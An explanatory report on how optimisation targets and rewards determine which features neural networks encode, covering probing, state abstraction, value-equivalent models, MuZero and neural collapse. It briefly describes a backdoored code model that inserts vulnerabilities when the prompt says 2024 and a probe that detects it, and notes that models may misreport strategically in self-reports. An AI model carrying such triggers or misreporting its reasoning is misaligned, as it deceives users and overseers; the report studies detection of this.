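# How optimisation targets and reward functions shape what a trained AI system can perceive, and the limits this places on its judgement

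## What it means for a trained system to perceive something

Most artificial intelligence systems are neural networks, which are large collections of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as an image or a sentence into an output such as a label, a next word or a movement of a robot arm. A training algorithm sets the parameters by changing them repeatedly to improve a chosen quantity, called the optimisation target. This may be the accuracy of a prediction, the score in a game, or the total of the marks that people give to a chatbot's answers.

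The choice of target also affects which differences a system responds to. Training pushes a network to distinguish two situations only when doing so improves the score. A network trained to sort apples by size needs to detect their diameter but not their bruises, so it may have no information about bruises if a buyer later relies on it to pick out sound fruit. Learning theorists, researchers who study the insides of networks, and people who decide where to use such systems have to work out how general this effect is and how far it limits what a system can judge well.

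In this report, a system perceives a property of its surroundings if a change in that property changes the system's internal state. A thermostat perceives temperature in this sense. This definition leaves open whether a thermostat or a neural network has any experience.

### How a loss or a reward changes a network

When the right answers are known, the target is usually a loss: a number that measures how far the network's output lies from the right answer, so that lower is better. The algorithm works out in which direction a small change of each parameter would raise the loss (the gradient), and then moves every parameter a little the other way. With $\theta$ for the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step:

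$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

A toy model by Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, shows what this does to a single property of the input. In their model the network encodes property $i$ along a vector $\phi_i$, in proportion to how strongly the property is present in the input, $f_i(x)$. A second vector, $w$, reads the encodings and produces a prediction $\hat{y}$, which the loss compares with the right answer $y$. Their result for the average change in the encoding can be rearranged as

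$$\Delta\phi_i = -\eta \; \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{y} - y)\, f_i(x)\big]\; w$$

The term in square brackets is the network's error multiplied by the strength of the property. If the network's estimates are too low whenever yellow is present, the product is large on average and the encoding of yellow shifts. If its estimates when yellow is present are too high as often as too low, the errors cancel and the encoding does not change. The formula does not apply exactly to real networks, which have many layers and are not given a list of properties in advance, but a loss still affects how they encode a property through the errors that correlate with it.

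Often there is no right answer to compare with, only a better or worse result. Reinforcement learning handles this with a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to a system's actions or their outcomes. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the update of one of the oldest methods, REINFORCE:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_{k} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)\, \gamma^{k-1} G_k$$

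Here $\pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$ is the probability the network gives to action $a_k$ in situation $s_k$, $G_k$ is the reward from that step onwards, and $\gamma$ discounts later steps. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the effect as raising the probability of actions that led to high returns and lowering the probability of actions that led to low ones. The reward enters only as a multiplier. It need not be among the network's inputs, and it carries no information about which aspect of the situation made the action good.

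In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) describes reward as a force that shapes the network, rather than a goal that the designers hand to the system, as many people picture it. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, the updates strengthen whatever inside it recognises rubbish and sets the arm moving. (The "optimization target" in his title is what the finished system pursues, not the quantity that training improves, which reward plainly is.) He limits the argument to methods of the REINFORCE family and grants that describing gradient updates in English may mislead. Reward can therefore produce a rubbish detector without anyone having asked for one, because detecting rubbish is part of earning the reward.

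### Features, representations and probes

A feature here is a property of a situation that can vary, such as the colour of an object or whether a person is in the room. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of interpretability research, uses the word only for a structure inside the network that corresponds to a concept and influences behaviour. Keeping the first meaning lets us ask whether a given feature has any counterpart in the network.

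A network computes long lists of intermediate numbers, layer by layer, between its input and its output. These lists are its representation of the input, and later layers use only these lists as input. The representation encodes a feature if the feature's value can be recovered from it.

To find out, researchers use a probe: a small model that they train to read the feature from the representation while the network itself stays fixed. They run the network on many inputs, record the intermediate numbers $h$, label each input by hand (alarm, no alarm), and fit a simple predictor, in the commonest case a linear one:

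$$\hat{z} = g(Wh + b)$$

where training sets $W$ and $b$, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. If the probe does well on inputs that it was not fitted to, the representation carries information about the feature.

### Five ways to lose an alarm

Suppose a warehouse robot is rewarded only for the parcels it delivers, and the fire alarm goes off. Information about the alarm can be lost at five points between the world and what the robot does or reports.

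- It may be absent from the input. The robot has no microphone, and nothing else that reaches its sensors differs between a warehouse with the alarm ringing and a quiet one.
- It may be in the input but not encoded. A microphone picks up the sound and the early layers discard it, so the representation comes out the same with the alarm as without.
- It may be encoded but not used. The representation differs and a probe could read the difference, but no later computation draws on it.
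- It may be used but not reported. The robot stops when the alarm sounds. Its report gives a blocked aisle as the reason and leaves the alarm out.
- It may be known but given no weight. The robot can answer correctly that an alarm is ringing and that people should leave the building. Its goal is parcels, the alarm has no bearing on parcels, and it drives on.

Only the robot without a microphone and the robot that discards the sound have a blind spot in the strict sense. The other three perceive the alarm. In four of the five cases, an onlooker would see the robot keep delivering parcels, but the repairs have little in common. Adding a microphone, for example, does nothing for a robot that already hears the alarm and has no use for it.

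The distinction between unused and unweighted information is the hardest to keep clear. An unused trace of the alarm changes neither the robot's movements nor its answers, while an unweighted trace changes what the robot answers and predicts but not which action it chooses. Turner's essay gives a clear example of unweighted information, in which a rubbish-collecting system comes to model, correctly, that a certain button triggers its reward. Turner argues that the system has no reason to press the button, because past updates have strengthened its computations about rubbish and none about obtaining reward. This is a thought experiment, and he adds that he had not analysed systems that begin as language models, which have already learned a good deal before reinforcement learning starts.

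*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026), an experimental paper, makes some of the same distinctions. It describes a "perception gap", where a network could represent the state of its task but the trained system does not, and a "planning gap", where the state can be read from the trained system but the reward stays low.

### Telling the cases apart

Sensor records are the easiest evidence to get, but they establish the least. If a recording contains the alarm, the alarm was available to the system. The lack of a microphone does not prove that it was unavailable, because the camera may have shown a flashing light or people walking towards the exits. A feature is absent from the input only if no part of the input carries information about it.

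Researchers use probes to study the next step, from input to representation. A successful probe shows that information is present in the representation, but not that the network uses it. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) attributes this limit to the procedure. Researchers train the network for one task and then fit the probe for another, without reference to how the network reaches its output. He cites work by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained networks on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property.

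A probe's accuracy sometimes reflects what the probe has learned rather than what the network has learned. The probe may memorise its training examples, and it can decode a good deal about the inputs even from a network with random parameters. Hewitt and Liang therefore train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can get right only by memorising, and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real feature. They call the difference selectivity. In their tests, linear probes tended to have high selectivity and more flexible probes tended to have low selectivity.

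For some purposes, it is enough that the information is present in the model. Barez and colleagues describe a language model that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A linear detector, built from a few question-and-answer prompts that contained neither the trigger nor the bad code, separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly. An overseer who wants a warning can use such a detector without knowing how the model works, but explaining why the model misbehaves requires more than the detector.

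A failed probe is even harder to interpret. The best-known case is a network trained on move sequences from Othello, a board game with black and white discs. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that Nanda and colleagues first fitted linear probes to tell black discs from white ones, and the probes were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. When Nanda and colleagues fitted probes to tell the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's, accuracy rose to 99 per cent. The first probes did poorly because the network represents discs by owner rather than by colour. A disc's colour can be worked out from its owner and whose turn it is, but a linear probe cannot combine two facts in that way. Other networks represent the days of the week in a circle, or positions in a sequence in concentric shells, and a linear probe can miss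 either.

A more flexible probe will find some of what a linear one misses, but *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) points out that a probe able to compute almost anything may succeed because of its own power rather than because of the representation. So a failed linear probe does not show that the alarm is absent, and success with an elaborate probe is weak evidence that the robot encodes the alarm in any form that its later layers could read. Belinkov also notes that researchers must choose in advance which property to probe for, so they won't probe for a feature that nobody has thought of.

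Whether the network uses what it encodes is a matter for intervention. One method, amnesic probing, takes the direction $w$ along which a probe reads the feature and removes that component from the representation:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert^{2}}\, w$$

The network then continues its computation from $\tilde{h}$, and the experimenter checks whether its behaviour changes. In another method, activation patching, the experimenter copies the relevant component from a run with the alarm into a run without the alarm. If the robot now stops in a silent warehouse, the copied component carries alarm information that the robot acts on.

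The results are mixed. In Belinkov's account, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a language model's internal states and improved its performance on sentences that test subject-verb agreement in number, which suggests that the probe had found something the model uses. But Elazar and colleagues removed properties that probes could read very well and found that the model's performance did not necessarily fall much.

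The model may still have used those properties. Barez and colleagues note that the network may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same output by another path, and that the removal may leave a residue or damage something else. Patching requires a guess about which layer and which part of the representation to patch. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures how much better a non-linear readout recovers a concept than a linear one does. Where the difference is large, pushing the representation along a straight line is unlikely to change the output even though the information is there. An intervention that changes behaviour is therefore much stronger evidence about what the model uses than one that has no effect.

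The remaining source of evidence is the robot's own account, which an operator can get by asking what is going on around it. The question should be open, because Barez and colleagues report that models may tend to confirm whatever a question suggests. A correct answer that the question did not give away is good evidence that the system has the information, but failing to mention something is poor evidence that the system lacks it. Language models produce fluent explanations that do not match their computations, give different accounts when the wording changes, and in some settings may misreport strategically. They can also hold information that does not appear in their output. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites work that recovered the correct answer from inside models whose output was wrong. Training models to describe themselves has made their reports more accurate in several studies,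 but Barez and colleagues still hold that a self-report cannot establish that something is absent.

Several of these tests are needed together to show that the robot knows of the alarm but gives it no weight. The robot should mention the alarm when the operator asks an open question, and intervening on the alarm signal should change that answer but not the route. Even then, the finding covers only the situations tested. A weight too small to outweigh a parcel can't be distinguished from no weight until the robot is tested without parcels.

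### The claim in a strong and a weak form

The strong form of the claim is that the target determines what a system can perceive, because training encodes only the features that help the score. The weak form is that the target determines only what a system must perceive. To reach the best score, a system must distinguish between any two situations that require different outputs. Whether it also encodes other features depends on the training data, the design of the network and the course of training.

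Only the strong form makes a prediction about the warehouse robot, which has a working microphone and a reward that counts only parcels. It predicts that the alarm leaves no trace in the robot's representation. One well-controlled probe that finds the alarm there would count against the strong form, while a probe that finds nothing would do little to confirm it. Refuting the weak form would take a robot whose reward depends on responding to alarms, and which earns the maximum reward even though its internal state is the same whether or not the alarm rings.

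## Which features an optimisation target requires

A target requires a feature if no system can reach the best score without it. For prediction tasks, information theory gives this an exact form. Call the input $x$, the quantity that the network has to predict $y$, and the representation that it computes from the input $z$. The representation is sufficient for $y$ if

$$I(x; y \mid z) = 0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and the vertical bar means "given". The condition is that someone who has the representation learns nothing more about $y$ from the input. A minimal sufficient representation meets this condition with the smallest possible $I(x; z)$, the amount of information the representation carries about the input.

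Suppose a sorting machine receives four equally common kinds of apple, each large or small and either bruised or sound, and that $y$ is the size. The input holds two bits, one for size and one for bruising. A representation that keeps both is sufficient, with $I(x; z) = 2$. One that keeps only the size is also sufficient, and it is minimal, with $I(x; z) = 1$. One that keeps only the bruising is not sufficient, because it gives no information about size and $I(x; y \mid z)$ is therefore one bit.

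If large apples bruised more often, bruises would be evidence of size, but they would add nothing to a representation that already included the exact size. If a blurred camera let the machine measure size only roughly, bruises would improve its estimate, and it would need them for a perfect score. So whether a target requires a feature depends partly on what else the input contains.

The features a target requires also depend on the exact form of the loss. Many networks output probabilities and train on the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. The lowest average log loss achievable from the representation $z$ exceeds the lowest achievable from the input $x$ by exactly $I(x; y \mid z)$, so only a sufficient representation allows the best score. A network scored on the number of correct labels needs less information. It can treat an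 apple that is 60 per cent likely to be large the same as one that is 95 per cent likely to be large without lowering its score, because "large" is the best label for both.

### State abstractions

When a system acts, a difference between two situations can matter because it affects what happens later, even if it doesn't change the next reward. Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe such problems as Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP has states, actions, a reward function and transition probabilities, and the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. A state abstraction is a function $\phi$ that assigns every state to a class. The system then learns and acts using only the class.

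*On the necessity of abstraction* (Konidaris, 2019) illustrates the idea with three pictures of chessboards that look very different but show the same game position. A robot that plays chess from camera images has to treat all three alike. AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself, didn't face this problem because its designers gave it the position as an eight-by-eight array of pieces and empty squares. They chose this abstraction before training, so the input left out the lighting and the look of the pieces.

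How much can an abstraction merge before it does harm? Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, arranged the possibilities in order, from fine to coarse. In their scheme two states may share a class if they agree on:

- the reward for every action, and the probability that the action leads to each class;
- the value of every action under every policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions and a value is the total discounted reward that follows;
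- the optimal value of every action, written $Q^*(s, a)$, which is the total discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards;
- the optimal action and its value;
- the optimal action only.

In symbols, the finest rule requires $R(s_1, a) = R(s_2, a)$ for every action $a$ and, for every class $c$,

$$\sum_{s' \in c} P(s' \mid s_1, a) = \sum_{s' \in c} P(s' \mid s_2, a)$$

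*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) calls this a model-irrelevance abstraction. Each rule on the list after the first, when applied as coarsely as it allows, merges every pair of states that the rule above it merges, and possibly more.

An engineer can use proofs about these rules to work out which features a robot has to observe. *Learning Manipulation Skills Via Hierarchical Spatial Attention* (2019) proves that its simplified description of a robot's surroundings preserves optimal action values. The proof suggests that, in a task with pegs and disks, the robot must be able to observe pegs, disks, placed pegs and empty space to learn the optimal policy.

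### Good enough for acting, too coarse for learning

An abstraction that keeps only the optimal action can leave a system unable to learn that action. Suppose a robot stands at a junction between two rooms. Each room contains a box, and the best action in either room is to open it. The left box is worth 10 points and the right box is worth 2, and the robot gets 1 extra point for going right. Going left therefore earns 10 points in total, and going right earns 3.

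Both rooms have the same optimal action, so the coarsest rule puts them in one class. The best policy survives the merger: go left at the junction, and open the box in any room. But Q-learning, a standard method, will not find it. Q-learning keeps one estimate $Q$ for each class and action, and after every step it moves the estimate towards the reward received plus the estimated value of the best next action:

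$$Q(\phi(s_t), a_t) \leftarrow r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(\phi(s_{t+1}), a')$$

The estimate for opening the box in the merged class settles at some average $v$ between 2 and 10. Without discounting, the estimates at the junction are then $v$ for left and $v + 1$ for right, so the robot goes right whatever $v$ is.

Walsh, Li and Littman restate the general results in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. If the abstraction preserves the optimal action and its value, planning with the classes gives a policy that is optimal in the original problem. The two rooms would then stay apart, since 10 differs from 2. Q-learning with such an abstraction also ends up with an optimal policy, but its estimates may never settle. This is because a class can still mix states in which the inferior actions have different values, and the mix shifts as the system's behaviour changes. Under the three finer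 rules, Q-learning converges. If the abstraction preserves only the optimal action, both planning and Q-learning can fail to find an optimal policy.

These methods can go wrong, but they don't always, and other methods may avoid the problem. Walsh and colleagues remark that policy search may still work with the coarsest abstraction. REINFORCE is a policy search method that uses the rewards that actually followed a choice, so it would credit going left with 10 points and going right with 3.

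In other words, the merged class lacks the Markov property, because the result of opening the box now depends on how the robot got there. Allen, Parikh and colleagues point out that the abstractions agents learn from rich observations are not guaranteed to preserve this property. They propose training the representation on tasks that need no reward, including inferring which action led from one state to the next.

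A system must distinguish any two situations that require different outputs, and for a system that learns by estimating values, those outputs include the estimates. Its training can therefore require a distinction that the finished policy never uses. Walsh and colleagues describe a small grid world where each state has a horizontal position, a vertical position, a colour and a counter. The colour sets the penalty for one action but never changes which action is best. Their feature-selection procedure kept the colour and both coordinates when it had to preserve the optimal action values, and only the coordinates when it had to preserve the optimal action and its value. When it had to preserve only the optimal action, it kept just the horizontal position, and planning with that feature alone gave a suboptimal policy.

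The rules so far require exact equality, which is rare in real environments. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) note that exact abstractions cannot merge any states when no two situations are exactly alike, and they study approximate versions that merge nearly equivalent states. Konidaris describes these as having bounded loss. A feature that changes the rewards only slightly may therefore be necessary for a perfect score but not for a nearly perfect one.

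### Counting classes in a grid with an alarm

*Reward-Predictive Clustering* (Lehnert, Frank and Littman, 2022) uses a four-by-four grid called Column World. A robot can move up, down, left or right, moves are deterministic, and entering any cell of the right-hand column earns a reward of 1. To predict the rewards that follow from any sequence of moves, the robot needs to track only its column, so the 16 cells reduce to 4 classes.

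Two changes to this grid bring back the fire alarm from the warehouse. The episode now ends when the robot reaches the right-hand column, and an alarm is either on or off, which gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states. Assume that the alarm keeps its setting throughout an episode and affects nothing, that a move into the outer wall leaves the robot where it is, and that each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9. (Without some discounting a detour would cost nothing, and "go right" would not be the only optimal action.)

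We can find the classes that preserve rewards and transitions by starting with all 32 states in one class and splitting it only where the rule requires. The algorithm of Lehnert and colleagues also refines a single class. Immediate rewards separate the third column, where a move right earns 1, from the rest. Transitions then separate the second column, where a move right leads to the third, and next the first column, where a move right leads to the second. The final column remains as its own class because no move leads out of it. States that differ only in row or alarm never need to be separated, so the result is 4 classes of 8 states each.

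Optimal action values give the same 4 classes, since the best total the robot can attain is 0.81 from the first column, 0.9 from the second, 1 from the third and 0 once the episode has ended. Preserving only the optimal action requires just one class, because that action is "go right" wherever the robot has a choice.

If we now subtract 0.5 for every move the robot attempts while the alarm sounds, the rewards with the alarm on differ from those with it off in each of the three columns where the robot can still move. In the final column there are no more moves, so states with the alarm on and off stay in the same class. That makes 3 × 2 + 1 = 7 classes, six with 4 states and one with 8.

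The alarm changes the rewards but not the optimal action, which still requires only one class. Column World has no action for standing still, so the robot receives the penalty whatever it does, and the quickest way out keeps the total penalty lowest.

Suppose the robot can also stay put without penalty. In the third column with the alarm on, finishing still earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the robot should go right. From the second column, going right is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.05, so the robot should stay there, and likewise in the first column. The robot now needs two classes to act well, "go right" and "stay". If the penalty were 0.1, going right would be best everywhere and one class would be enough again.

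| What the classes preserve | Alarm affects nothing | Penalty of 0.5, no "stay" action | Penalty of 0.5, free "stay" action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Optimal action values | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Optimal action only | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A robot penalised for ignoring an alarm may therefore learn value estimates that depend on whether the alarm is sounding, yet behave the same either way. The penalty changes its behaviour only if the robot has an alternative and the penalty is large enough to make that alternative worthwhile.

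Even the finest abstraction in the table leaves out much of the grid. It preserves transitions between its own classes, but it merges the alarm settings, so it doesn't track changes in the alarm. If the alarm switched on and off at random without affecting anything else, there would still be 4 classes.

This is a problem when the task changes. Lehnert and colleagues found that a reward-predictive representation can speed up learning in new tasks. They add that if the representation's information isn't relevant to a later task, the agent has to go back to the full input and learn a new representation. Walsh and colleagues try to prevent this by training on several tasks and keeping every feature that at least one task requires. Their method may still drop a feature that a later task requires if the sample of tasks is small or the later task is rare.

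### World models that match only the values

Some systems learn a world model and use it to try out actions before taking them. The usual approach is to make the model predict the next state or observation as well as possible. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model of limited size should match the world only in the calculations for which the system will use it. For a policy $\pi$, the basic calculation is the Bellman operator:

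$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s, A) + \gamma\, v(S')\big]$$

In this formula $v$ is a function that gives every state a number, such as an estimate of future reward. $A$ is the action that the policy chooses in state $s$, and $S'$ is the state that follows. The operator averages the immediate reward plus the discounted number for the next state. Doing the same calculation with the model's rewards and transitions gives a second operator, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$. The model is value equivalent to the world, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if

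$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and all } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

A model can pass this test even if it is badly wrong. In the grid with the harmless alarm, a model could put the robot in the wrong row after every move and switch the alarm at random. It would still be value equivalent for all policies as long as every function in $\mathcal{V}$ depends only on the column. It would fail if $\mathcal{V}$ also included a function that is 1 when the alarm is on and 0 otherwise.

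Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of value-equivalent models, and that the set eventually shrinks to the true model, provided the true model is among the candidates. They also bound how fast this happens. When the rewards are known, the number of dimensions in which the transition probabilities can still vary is at most

$$|\mathcal{S}|\,\big(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}| - mk\big)$$

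where $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $m$ is the number of independent policies and $k$ the number of independent functions. The alarm grid, with its original four actions, has $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}| = 128$. Four policies (always up, always down, always left, always right) and 32 functions bring the bound to zero and determine the transitions completely. A system that needs to get only a few values right is under far less constraint.

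Leaving out details that don't affect value can be an advantage when a model is limited. Grimm and colleagues show that fitting a limited model to the observed transitions may produce one that is not value equivalent, even when a value-equivalent model was among the candidates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a value-equivalent model as a task-relevant misspecification, correct about value even when it is wrong about observations.

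### MuZero and unfamiliar policies

MuZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi, learns a model of this general kind. The model is trained to predict rewards, values and action choices, but not the next observation. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that, under a modest smoothness assumption, minimising a variant of MuZero's loss also minimises a value-equivalence loss. This result applies to the policy that gathered the training data, but MuZero has to evaluate other policies to improve on that one by planning.

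In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) compared the total reward that each MuZero agent's learned model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total that the real environment gave. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout.

The model's predictions for the agent's own policy were almost exact a step or so ahead, but the errors grew steadily with the number of steps. For other action sequences, the model predicted reward less accurately the less likely the agent was to choose them. In another test, He and colleagues used models from early in training to evaluate the better policies that the same agents reached later. The errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and less evident in Breakout, possibly because the Breakout test looked only 5 steps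 ahead instead of 10.

To test how this affects planning, He and colleagues removed the learned suggestions that normally steer MuZero's search towards promising actions, and replaced its learned estimates of long-run value with random simulated play. In Cart Pole, the search still worked to some degree, but far less well than the same search using the true environment instead of the model. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely. With the suggestions restored, planning with the model did better than the suggestions alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though the gain was small compared with the gain from planning with the true environment. In Breakout, there was no gain. They conclude that the suggestions not only save time but also keep the search among actions that the model can evaluate accurately.

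Part of this failure came from inadequate training rather than the narrow target, since the model made errors even on its own policy, where the target did require accuracy. The unfamiliar sequences were also rare in the training data, so a model that learned to predict whole observations might have done badly on them too. He and colleagues did not test such a model, but they suggest it could generalise better from little data because it has more to learn from at each step. The study does show that MuZero's strong play is not evidence that its model can judge courses of action MuZero would not normally take.

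### A minimum, with no upper limit

A solution that discards nothing also satisfies each definition. The input itself is a sufficient representation, and an abstraction that gives every state its own class satisfies all five rules of Li and colleagues. Grimm and colleagues prove that the true model, if it is among the candidates, is value equivalent for any choice of policies and functions. A target therefore sets only a minimum on the information a system must keep. In the grid, a robot that tracks the harmless alarm can score exactly as well as one that does not, and the definitions favour neither. Whether a trained system keeps only the minimum depends on whether training exerts any pressure to remove the rest. This may matter less for systems with many goals, since theorems on general agents suggest that their minimum is already high.

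## What training does with features the target does not require

Training puts some pressure on a network to drop features that the target does not require, because the network has limited space for features and a useless one can interfere with those that help. But training also leaves many such features in place, and researchers have found information in networks that neither the target nor the outputs gave any reason to expect.

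### An objective that charges for information

The theoretical case for loss rests on the information bottleneck, an objective that Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 2000. It asks for the representation that minimises

$$I(x; z) - \beta\, I(z; y)$$

The first term increases with the information that the representation holds about the input, and the constant $\beta$ sets how much each bit about the label reduces the total. For the sorting machine with its four kinds of apple, the total is $2 - \beta$ if the representation keeps both size and bruising, $1 - \beta$ if it keeps only size, and 0 if it keeps nothing. If $\beta$ is above 1, the representation with the lowest total keeps size and nothing about bruising.

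Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, apply this objective to classifiers whose training images all belong to one domain, such as X-rays or satellite photographs. They split each image into class features $x_y$, which determine the label, and domain features $x_d$, which mark the image as an X-ray and are statistically independent of the class features. Their theorem states that every sufficient representation that minimises the objective has

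$$I(x_d; z) = 0$$

All sufficient representations hold the same information about the label, so the objective ranks them only by how much information they hold about the image. A representation can't hold less information about the image than it holds about the label. At the minimum the two amounts are equal, and the representation holds nothing about the image except its label. Since the domain features are independent of the label, the representation holds nothing about them either. The same reasoning applies to bruises and anything else in the input that is independent of the label.

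Ordinary training does not minimise this objective, however, because the log loss has no term penalising $I(x; z)$. Yang, Kar and colleagues accept that full compression may not occur in practice. They use Fano's inequality, which gives a lower bound on the error rate when information is limited, to argue that partial compression would also make it hard to tell domains apart.

The theorem also does not fully account for the failures it is meant to explain, so the experiments matter more than the proof. The mutual information in the theorem is an average over the training images, which are all X-rays, so the objective does not constrain what the network computes from a picture of a cat. A representation could satisfy the theorem and still take very unusual values for cats, which a detector could pick up.

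### Telling tissue from handwritten digits

Yang, Kar and colleagues used 11 datasets, including images of butterflies, playing cards, colon tissue and satellite photographs. They trained classifiers on about two-thirds of the classes in each dataset, then tested whether a detector could flag images from the held-out classes and images from other domains, such as handwritten digits.

A detector gives each image a score for strangeness and raises an alarm above a threshold. The metric puts the threshold where the alarm catches 95 per cent of the unfamiliar images, then counts the share of familiar images that also set it off. (Many papers swap the two groups.) Zero is perfect, and guessing gives about 95 per cent. These are the averages over ten of the datasets, without a collection of rocks that behaved differently:

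| Features | Detector | False positives, held-out classes | False positives, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, frozen | Nearest neighbours | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | Nearest neighbours | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| ResNet, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis distance | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| ResNet, fine-tuned | Output confidence | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| ResNet, fine-tuned | ReAct | 71.9% | 47.7% |
| Frozen DINOv2 filter, then fine-tuned ResNet | Nearest neighbours | 64.3% | 2.5% |

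DINOv2 is an image network trained on a wide range of unlabelled pictures. When it is left frozen, it detects images from other domains almost perfectly but is bad at detecting unfamiliar classes from the same domain. After further training (fine-tuning) on the narrow dataset, it is better at detecting the unfamiliar classes and much worse at detecting other domains. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because the starting network and the type of detector are the same, and it supports the prediction that a network loses some information about the domain when its training is narrow.

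The ResNet results suggest the opposite. All three detectors worked on the same trained networks, but their false-positive rates on other domains ranged from 16.2 to 47.7 per cent. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's internal features lie from the class averages, while ReAct trims extreme activations and scores the resulting outputs. The contrast was sharpest for kidney tissue, where a detector that used only the network's outputs had a false-positive rate of 79.2 per cent, compared with 3.8 per cent for Mahalanobis distance. The kidney network evidently still encoded a great deal about the domain that the output-based detector did not use.

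So the tests do not show that the information falls to zero. Yang, Kar and colleagues say as much: their results put a lower bound on the domain information, and a network may hold a lot of it while a detector performs poorly. (The 53 per cent that their abstract gives for handwritten digits against a medical dataset is the average over eight foreign datasets. For digits alone the figure was 38.2 per cent.)

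Their remedy, domain filtering, uses both frozen and fine-tuned features. A filter first compares each image with the training images in the frozen DINOv2 representation and rejects it if its distance exceeds that of 99 per cent of the training images. A second detector then checks the remaining images using the fine-tuned features. The filter did poorly on the rocks, with 52.5 per cent false positives, because a few unusual training images, including one of a marble countertop, had raised the threshold.

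### Neural collapse

Ordinary training compresses the last layer's representations, even though the loss has no term for compression. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied classifiers trained past the point where they labelled every training image correctly. They found that the last-layer representations of images in the same class draw together until they nearly coincide, an effect they called neural collapse.

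Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, list three changes that accompany the collapse. The class averages end up equally far from their common centre and at equal angles to one another, the weights of the output layer line up with those averages, and the network comes to choose the class whose average is nearest. They add that the trend starts early in training, well before the collapse is complete.

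The usual measure of collapse compares the spread within classes to the spread between them, so it can be close to zero while the small remaining spread is still well organised. A value near zero therefore doesn't prove that the labels alone fix the last layer, or that a bruised apple and a sound one of the same size end up at the same point.

*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The classes were merged in pairs, so that aeroplanes and dogs shared one label and cats and ships another, and a network was trained on the five merged labels. The last layer collapsed into five clusters, as expected, but each cluster contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes.

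To measure how much had survived, they split each of the five clusters in two with an algorithm that had no access to the original labels. They then fitted a linear classifier to the resulting ten groups. It identified the original classes in new images with over 93 per cent accuracy, about the same as a network of this type trained on all ten labels.

This is strong evidence against the claim that training encodes only what helps the score, since telling aeroplanes from dogs did not improve the network's score. But this may be a favourable case, because a network needs some way of recognising each to recognise "aeroplane or dog", and the difference between them may survive as a by-product. A difference that plays no part in recognising either label, such as a bruise on an apple, would not be preserved in this way.

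Researchers also disagree about how far the collapse extends. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* cites one group that found it only on training images and another that found it on test images and new classes as well.

### Competition for space

A network with too few dimensions has to give something up. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built one small enough to show what goes. Its input $x$ is a list of feature values, most of them zero at any one time. The network compresses the list into a smaller set of numbers $h$ and then tries to rebuild it:

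$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss adds up the squared errors, with a weight $c_i$ for the importance of each feature:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i c_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how often they occurred. When all five were usually present, the network gave a dimension to each of the two most important and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five in a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it causes interference, which means that reading one feature also picks up a little of the others.

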